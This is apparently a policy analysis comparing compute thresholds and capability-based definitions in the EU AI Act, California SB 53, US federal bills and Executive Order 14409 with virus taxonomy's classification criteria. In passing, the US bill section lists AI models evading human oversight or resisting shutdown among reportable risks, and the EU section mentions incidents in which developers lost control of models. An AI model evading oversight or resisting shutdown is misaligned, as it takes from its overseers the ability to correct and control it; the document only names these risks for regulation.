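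Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, suggest that a model just below a compute threshold can outperform one just above it. Epoch fitted curves relating models' training compute to their scores on standard tests, then used the curves to estimate the compute of models whose true figures it knew. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but had the scores expected of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute. Some of the difference is noise, since the method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was too low.

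Companies have mostly used more efficient algorithms to build better models instead of cheaper ones, so the best models have stayed well above the compute thresholds. The efficiency gains matter more for companies behind the leaders. If a law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

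Until recently, most of a language model's ability came from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, and that this later training improved the model's reasoning far more than its share of the compute would suggest.

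The European and Californian totals both include reinforcement learning, but they count each operation equally, even though one operation of reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one of pre-training. The usual formula for estimating compute can also miss most of it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. A developer who counted only the training would leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute.

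Training-compute thresholds leave a bigger gap by not counting the compute spent when someone uses a model. A model can work through a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which software selects the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none attached duties to this kind of compute. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might match one trained with 10^26 if it used enough compute when answering. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the extra compute these models use when answering may change the relationship between training and performance.

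According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Adding this compute to the legal total would not work well, because the amount depends on the user and can change after release. The same model might be covered for one customer and not for another. This compute is better treated as a property of the system or of its use, and a law that defines covered models will probably have to deal with it separately.

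### Small models and narrow models

Distilled models can be more capable than expected from the training compute counted under the law, because the European Commission leaves out the parent model's compute. Small models can be surprisingly good even without this exclusion. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case, on a test of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2 per cent as much compute as the model's original training. Small models still seem less flexible across subjects, so they are a weaker objection to a law about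 general ability than to one about a particular danger.

The problem is worse for models built for one field. *ESM3*, which generates proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use its separate power to designate such a model as having systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, and this would be true even if the threshold were lower. Its acceptance is doubtful because its guidelines exclude models limited to a narrow task.

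Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and had found none by mid-2025. To cover smaller biology models, the revoked American executive order set a separate cut-off for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one, much as ICTV Study Groups set separate cut-offs for different groups of viruses.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

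Training runs have grown so fast that a threshold covering only a few models soon covers dozens. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass each threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that training released models would take 40 per cent of it, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023 and ran the calculation 1,000 times.

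| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP (median) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The 90 per cent ranges for the end of 2028 are wide, running from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and from 45 to 148 above 10^26.

Epoch AI's named list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. This fits the forecast of 23 such models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose plausible range extends well below that threshold.

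The best figures are still projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios giving about 10 and 80. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 is close to this, but both projections use Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

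It is difficult for outsiders to count the models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision estimates, because many developers do not publish enough detail. A regulator that can demand the compute figures has a considerable advantage.

These totals also differ from the number of models a law covers. They include models that European or American rules might not reach, such as those released only in China, and leave out modified versions that a law might count separately. In California and Illinois, the revenue condition also limits how many companies have the heaviest duties.

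Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover older models that probably do not pose systemic risks. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. This conflicts with the argument that the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. A legislature has to choose between covering the most advanced models of the day and covering every model above a fixed level of ability, because no single threshold can keep doing both.

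### The threshold as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Most later writers agree, including critics. Ansari calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen" but thinks they cannot regulate AI by themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common initial metric for deciding which models need further evaluation.

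This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold includes some harmless models, as long as a closer look follows and takes little effort. But nobody looks closely at the models that the filter excludes, so it doesn't answer the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous ones well unless the law has another way to bring them in. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, while SB 53 has no such provision.

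The defence also depends on what the law requires above the threshold. In California, covering a model unnecessarily mostly means some extra paperwork for its developer. Some of the proposed international agreements would ban training above their thresholds. Under a ban there would be no trained model to examine, so training compute itself would have to be a good measure of danger.

The California expert report of 2025 advised policymakers to choose thresholds according to each policy's purpose. It compared measures of a company's size, the cost of developing a model, the model's abilities and its effects after release. It found compute the most attractive measure of cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It described thresholds based on tests of risk or on actual impact as promising but harder to apply. It also said policymakers should be able to change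 both the number and the measure.

### Definitions relative to the best current models

A law could instead define the models it covers relative to the leading ones. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold at one-tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models passing it each year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 per cent ranges went as low as six and as high as 35. A regulator could set the figure at the start of each quarter so that developers knew it in advance.

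One unusually large training run could still change the threshold abruptly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 raised the record from 5.0 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. A threshold at one-tenth of the record would have risen about ninefold, from 5.0 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. A law using that threshold would have stopped covering Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both at about 3.8 × 10^25, because another company had trained a bigger model. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among the largest models, which would smooth out such jumps.

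*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by comparing abilities instead of compute. Its definition covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly covers a general-purpose model that does better, on either ordinary performance tests or assessments of high-risk abilities, than every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

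Such a definition would cover a highly capable model however little compute its developer used. For example, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with published parameters, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If its general abilities lagged by a similar amount, the definition would cover it.

Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which is based on test scores, a developer could not be sure whether a model was covered until after training, and someone would have to choose the tests. They accept that a compute threshold is easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They add that if progress slowed, very few systems would qualify, because last year's best score would be only slightly below this year's. Their definition also misses narrow models with dangerous abilities, so they suggest that a law could add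 separate thresholds for particular risks, any of which would be enough to cover a model.

A relative definition also stops covering older models as newer ones overtake them. Erben and colleagues point out that a once-risky model may become less dangerous as society develops defences, including some that use AI. Ending coverage of such a model makes sense. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen does not lose that ability when a competitor releases a better one.

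## The EU AI Act's list of criteria for models with systemic risk

Among AI laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the arrangement in virus taxonomy. For "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, it combines a general definition with a list of seven criteria, a panel of scientists and a power for the European Commission to revise the details. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that provide such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

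### Compute as a marker that a provider can dispute

*Article 51*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. The model may have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, at the end of the Act.

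Read literally, the definition of high-impact capabilities covers only models at least as capable as the best. It makes no allowance for models slightly behind, whereas Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI allows a year. Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for measuring capabilities but doesn't specify any. Under the same article, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

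Training compute therefore works as a diagnostic marker, like the nucleotide motif that identifies *Tobacco mosaic virus*. The Act defines the class by capability and uses compute to recognise its likely members. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Because a marker can misidentify a particular model, the Act lets the provider contest the result.

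Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider may add evidence that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The duties apply while the Commission considers this evidence. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties are treated as having applied since the model crossed the threshold.

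It is less clear what the provider has to prove. Article 52 refers to a model that meets the capability condition but still presents no systemic risk. In its FAQ, the Commission also allows a provider to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. This second argument gets easier to make every year. The leading developers now use far more than 10^25 FLOP, so a model just over the threshold will rarely match theirs. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, dozens of models are now above the threshold, and many of their providers could plausibly claim the exception. Virologists would look for a better marker if theirs produced that many false positives.

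Rebuttal does little about dangerous models that the threshold misses, because their providers have no reason to draw attention to them. Article 52 does require providers to give notice of any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it. But without agreed tests, a provider can easily conclude that its model lacks those capabilities. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

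### The seven criteria

For models that the threshold misses, the Commission can use Annex XIII, which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full.

| Criterion | What the Commission must consider | Cut-off in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | None |
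| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | None |
| (e) | Test results, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | None |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through the model's reach | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | None |

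The Commission has to take all seven criteria on the list into account, but a model need not score highly on any particular one. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". In principle, the Commission could designate a small model with few users because it acts with unusual autonomy.

It is harder to say whether one criterion can be sufficient. In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. That might mean autonomy is enough by itself, or only that it can decide a close case.

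Reach is the more disputed case, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether it is enough by itself. Suppose a mediocre chatbot has 10,000 business users in the EU. The annex presumes that its impact on the market is high, and Recital 111 treats a significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the chatbot's popularity could be enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) rejects this reading and argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That definition does tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. However, Article 51 itself refers to "capabilities or an impact", and the "or" is hard to explain if impact alone can never qualify a model.

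The annex sets no minimum number of criteria (k) that a model must meet, and it doesn't weight the criteria. Adding a k would be difficult because six of the seven criteria have no cut-off. Criterion (a), for example, is the number of parameters, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

Simply counting criteria would also give too much importance to size. *AI, Digital Platforms* describes only one of the seven as connected to compute, but developers usually calculate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. A model with very many parameters and a very large data set necessarily has high training compute, so it would meet (a), (b) and (c) together. Under a rule of four out of seven, it would need only one more, while a small model with dangerous abilities would have to meet all of (d) to (g).

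Annex XIII is polythetic only in the loose sense that no single listed property is necessary for membership. It does not meet Beckner's condition that each member have many of the properties. It also does not really define a class, because a model below the compute threshold enters the category by this route only when the Commission, guided by the criteria, decides that it should.

As with the American list of dangerous pathogens, officials weigh the criteria and everyone else only has to know the result. A provider does not break the law by failing to predict how the Commission would assess its model under Annex XIII. A vague list is therefore much more acceptable than it would be if developers had to apply it themselves.

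The vagueness still causes problems. A developer planning a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP cannot predict whether the Commission will designate it, and the annex does not ensure that the Commission will treat similar models alike. After six months, the provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to challenge it in court.

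### The scientific panel

The EU also has a standing body of specialists for the Act, a scientific panel that the Commission appointed, as ERA Portal Austria reported in *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission lists 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and it publishes their declarations of interest.

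Under *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must include the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of members must support it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes.

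The panel has less power than an ICTV Study Group. It can advise on how to classify and test models, but the Commission sets the criteria and decides whether a model meets them. The Commission does not have to act on an alert from the panel. In October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but the Commission's account of the panel's work does not mention any alert.

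### Who can change the threshold and the criteria

The Commission can amend parts of the AI Act through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power the legislators gave it. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. Article 52 allows it to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could therefore raise the 10^25 figure, set a cut-off for each criterion, or state how many criteria a model must meet.

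Criterion (d) already mentions thresholds for each type of input and output. If the Commission set them, they would resemble the separate cut-offs that Study Groups use for different groups of viruses.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits this power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may delegate changes only to the "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Court of Justice treats provisions that require political choices as essential. The 10^25 figure is presumably non-essential, since the legislators expressly let the Commission change it. But the Commission presumably could not abandon capability as the basis for regulation, because that would change what the law is for.

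Parliament and the Council can also veto a delegated act. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, either one can stop the measure by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. But they cannot veto the Commission's designation of a particular model, because that is an individual decision and not a delegated act.

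The ICTV does almost the reverse, with its members voting on every new species and Study Groups setting the criteria. The European arrangement suits a law better, since a change in the criteria could put duties on many companies at once.

So far the Commission has made little use of its freedom. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in mid-2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised", according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still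 had not committed to a new figure in April.

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the Act's text of 27 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect that month, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 and 52. The main changes in 2026 were therefore the panel's appointment and the start of enforcement in August.

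Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published this list or announced any designation based on Annex XIII, so nobody outside it can yet say how it would weigh the seven criteria. The begomovirus and anellovirus Study Groups, by contrast, have revised their cut-offs and published the results. The French and German lobbying suggests that Murphy's worry about people choosing criteria to suit themselves applies at least as much to AI as to viruses.

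### Models that design proteins

Biological AI models show the importance of the conditions that a model must meet before the criteria apply. One such model, ESM3, learned from proteins roughly as a language model learns from text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest, so it can help design proteins that do not exist in nature.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. This assessment is subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. The paper also cites Peppin and colleagues, who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Even if they are right about ESM3, a later model could be more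 dangerous, so it still matters whether the Act could cover such a model.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk under Annex XIII only if the model is general-purpose. Criterion (d) of the annex mentions "biological sequences", but a model that generates only these may not qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet this criterion. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

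In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) suggests two ways to include such models. One is to treat protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines do not specify human language. This reading is strained. The Commission said it chose language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge and reason", and people do not use protein sequences to communicate.

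Hopkins's other suggestion is stronger. Under the guidelines, a model that does not meet the usual criterion can still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate protein sequences and predict their structures and functions. These tasks all concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, as general, but Recital 99 suggests excluding it, since its examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video.

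The smallest version of ESM3 may not meet the compute part of the criterion either. *The Case for ESM3* credits this version with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but it has 1.4 billion parameters and the paper gives 771 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Training would have needed about 15 passes through that much data to reach even 10^23 FLOP. Hopkins attributes the figure of about 10^24 to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, which is much more plausible. The smallest version is the furthest below the threshold, but it is also the easiest to misuse, because anyone can download and run it. Users can reach the larger versions only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

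The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII has some use because it could apply to a general model that handles both text and DNA. But it cannot cover a specialised model that the Commission does not accept as general-purpose. The AI Act applies its flexible list only to general-purpose models, even though generality has little to do with how dangerous a biological model is.

The Commission could revise its guidelines without anyone else's approval. Hopkins prefers this to judging models one at a time, which could lead to uneven treatment and leave out any model that nobody brings to the AI Office. But guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. A delegated act that amended Annex XIII would not solve the problem either, because the annex applies only to general-purpose models and the Commission has no power under Articles 51 and 52 to redefine those. *The Case for ESM3* suggests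 amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Only Parliament and the Council could make that change.

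## Who may change the definition: United States laws, bills and orders

American lawmakers disagree widely about who should be able to change a definition like the one in the AI Act. In California, a state department may only recommend changes. At the other extreme, a presidential order of June 2026 lets the head of an intelligence agency use a classified test to decide which models count. Most bills before Congress fall between these two.

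### California's yearly recommendations

As of July 2025, California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law could keep up with technology (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, amendments had removed this power. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists the removal among several concessions to opponents, along with a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

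The act instead requires the Department of Technology to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology has to take five matters into account:

1. thresholds in international standards and federal rules, including any federal definition, which it must follow as far as the act's purposes allow;
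2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
3. how far a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the act will apply to it;
4. how complicated it is to work out whether the act applies;
5. whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three matters strongly favour training compute over a polythetic test based on capability evaluations. Such a test can't be run until the model exists, someone has to combine the results, and an outsider needs access to the model to check them. None of the five concerns how well the definition picks out dangerous models.

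The act gives the department the goal of making "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development. California has therefore chosen to cover the most advanced models of the day instead of every model above a fixed level of ability. As training runs grow, the department will have a reason to recommend a higher figure. It will have little reason to recommend covering a small model that could help someone make a weapon, because it is not at the frontier.

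Anyone could send the department comments through an online form until the end of May 2026, and the department may publish them with the senders' names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of reports to the Legislature, listed no report as filed as of early August 2026. Only a new act of the Legislature can change the definitions, whatever the department recommends.

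### A new definition that Congress must approve

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a federal testing programme, and nobody could release a system without doing so. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

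The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That requires a vote in both houses and normally the president's signature. Amending the act would take the same steps, so the Secretary gains little more than the right to draft the definition.

The Secretary would have more discretion in writing that draft than California's department has, because the bill doesn't list factors to consider or require the new definition to use a number. The Secretary could propose a polythetic test based on what the programme had learned from testing models. But Congress might never vote on it, just as it has left the 85 per cent figure in the smallpox law.

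The bill sets no timetable for reviewing the definition, but the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to explain how the rules could keep up with more efficient algorithms. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### A threshold that can only rise

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925, gives an official real but one-sided power to change the definition. Its compute threshold is meant to match California's, which is 10^26 operations, but the July text prints the figure as "10✖26", which read literally is 260. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the correct figure.

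Larger developers have heavier duties. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending means the law covers a well-funded company that sells very little, which California's revenue test would exempt from its heaviest duties.

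A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could issue regulations raising the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication, and it would apply only to later obligations. This wait would mostly delay relief for developers rather than give companies time to prepare for new duties, because a higher threshold can only release developers from their duties.

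Under the bill, the Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Under Secretary must take advances in algorithms into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary has no power to lower it, replace compute with another measure, or add a test of capability.

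Other parts of the bill make this limit more serious. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above the compute threshold. It would also stop states from adding their own duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such state laws. If the federal threshold missed a dangerous kind of model, states would have less freedom to regulate it themselves.

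The FRONTIER Act provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, which seem similar to Study Groups. The panels would advise on licences for the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, but they would have no role in deciding which models the law covers.

### Agencies that write the definition

SB 1047 would have given California's executive much more power than SB 53 does. According to the California Legislature's summary, it would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under SB 53, the state will receive recommendations by that date instead of binding rules. SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models within the agency. In his veto message, the governor mainly objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models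 while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The agency might have been able to address part of that objection by revising the definition, depending on how far its power went.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has no compute figure and leaves the whole definition to the Secretary of Commerce. Within 180 days, the Secretary would have to issue regulations with "capability or other thresholds" that determine which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would consult other agencies, developers, academics and security experts as appropriate.

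The bill also tells the Secretary what to emphasise. The thresholds must give particular weight to whether a model can do, or presents a significant risk of doing, the things that developers would have to report. These include:

- evading human oversight or resisting shutdown;
- helping with serious cyberattacks;
- helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
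- greatly speeding up AI research without being prompted to.

A Secretary could turn this list into a polythetic test, for example by covering any model that reaches a set score on two of the four. Requiring only one of the four would be more cautious and probably more sensible, since a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is useless for hacking. The Secretary could also use 10^26 FLOP as the only threshold. The bill does not rule this out, and ICTV Study Groups, which have similar freedom, often chose a single number.

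The bill doesn't schedule any review after the first regulations, although the Secretary could amend them. It requires the regulations to "designate" covered models but doesn't make clear whether they should name models or describe a class. If the regulations have to name models, the Secretary would need a new regulation for each one. Federal rulemaking usually takes months or longer, which is too slow for the pace of new releases.

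Neither the two House bills nor the Senate bill appears to have become law. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### A classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gives one official the most freedom. It tells several departments to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

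The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early. The developer can also help choose these partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

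Officials apply the difficult test here, as they do for the list of dangerous pathogens, but any laboratory can read that list. Secrecy may be partly justified here, because foreign governments could learn from a published cyber test what American agencies look for, and developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Both problems come from publishing the test itself, so the government could still publish the kinds of ability that count and roughly how capable a model has to be.

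The framework was due by the start of August 2026. Officials said they had finished it on time, but they did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account, from people briefed at White House meetings. They said that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks.

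If that account is right, the definition is monothetic, since a model has to meet all three conditions, two of which are vague. The first condition excludes open models, which anyone can download, even if they are as good at hacking as a closed model that the framework covers. The order itself does not exclude open models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers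 as unknown.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, so officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework.

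On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said that it was limiting the release at the government's request. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after this no developer could regard the framework as truly voluntary. The Center is an advocacy group and a frequent critic of the president, but the sequence of events supports its argument, because a company that has seen the government make a competitor withdraw its models has a strong reason to agree to a request.

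Mingyan Liu's narrower criticism, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The proposal would bring in specialists without making the test public, but it would not help a developer predict the result.

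### Comparison with the ICTV's procedure

The ICTV publishes its criteria, accepts proposals from anyone and identifies who decides. The table compares the American laws, bills and orders with the ICTV on those points and on review and challenge. The entries for the federal bills are based on the assumption that the usual law on federal regulations applies, which lets anyone comment on a proposed rule or petition an agency for a new one.

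| | Criteria published? | Who can propose a change? | Who decides? | Scheduled review | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTV | Yes, for each group of viruses | Anyone | Study Groups on criteria, members on species | Periodic, with no timetable | Public comment or a new proposal |
| SB 53 | Yes, in the act | The department, after public input | Legislature and governor | Yearly | Persuade the Legislature |
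| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, in the bill | Secretary of Energy, after public comment | Congress and the president | None for the definition | Persuade Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in the bill | Anyone, by petition | Under Secretary, for increases only | At least every two years | Sue over the regulation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, in regulations | The agency, after public comment | Government Operations Agency | Yearly | Sue over the regulation |
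| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, in regulations | Anyone, by petition | Secretary of Commerce | None | Sue over the regulation |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No public route | Director of the NSA | None | None in the order |

Three of the American designs have stricter rules on scheduled review than the ICTV. The FRONTIER Act, SB 1047 and the AI Incident Reporting Act would also offer a stronger means of challenge, because a company could ask a court to set aside an unlawful regulation, while a virologist who loses an argument with an ICTV Study Group can only try again.

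The ICTV is more open to outside proposals than federal agencies are, and it puts them through the same stages as a Study Group's own. A federal agency has to answer a petition, but it can refuse with a brief explanation, and courts rarely overturn a refusal.

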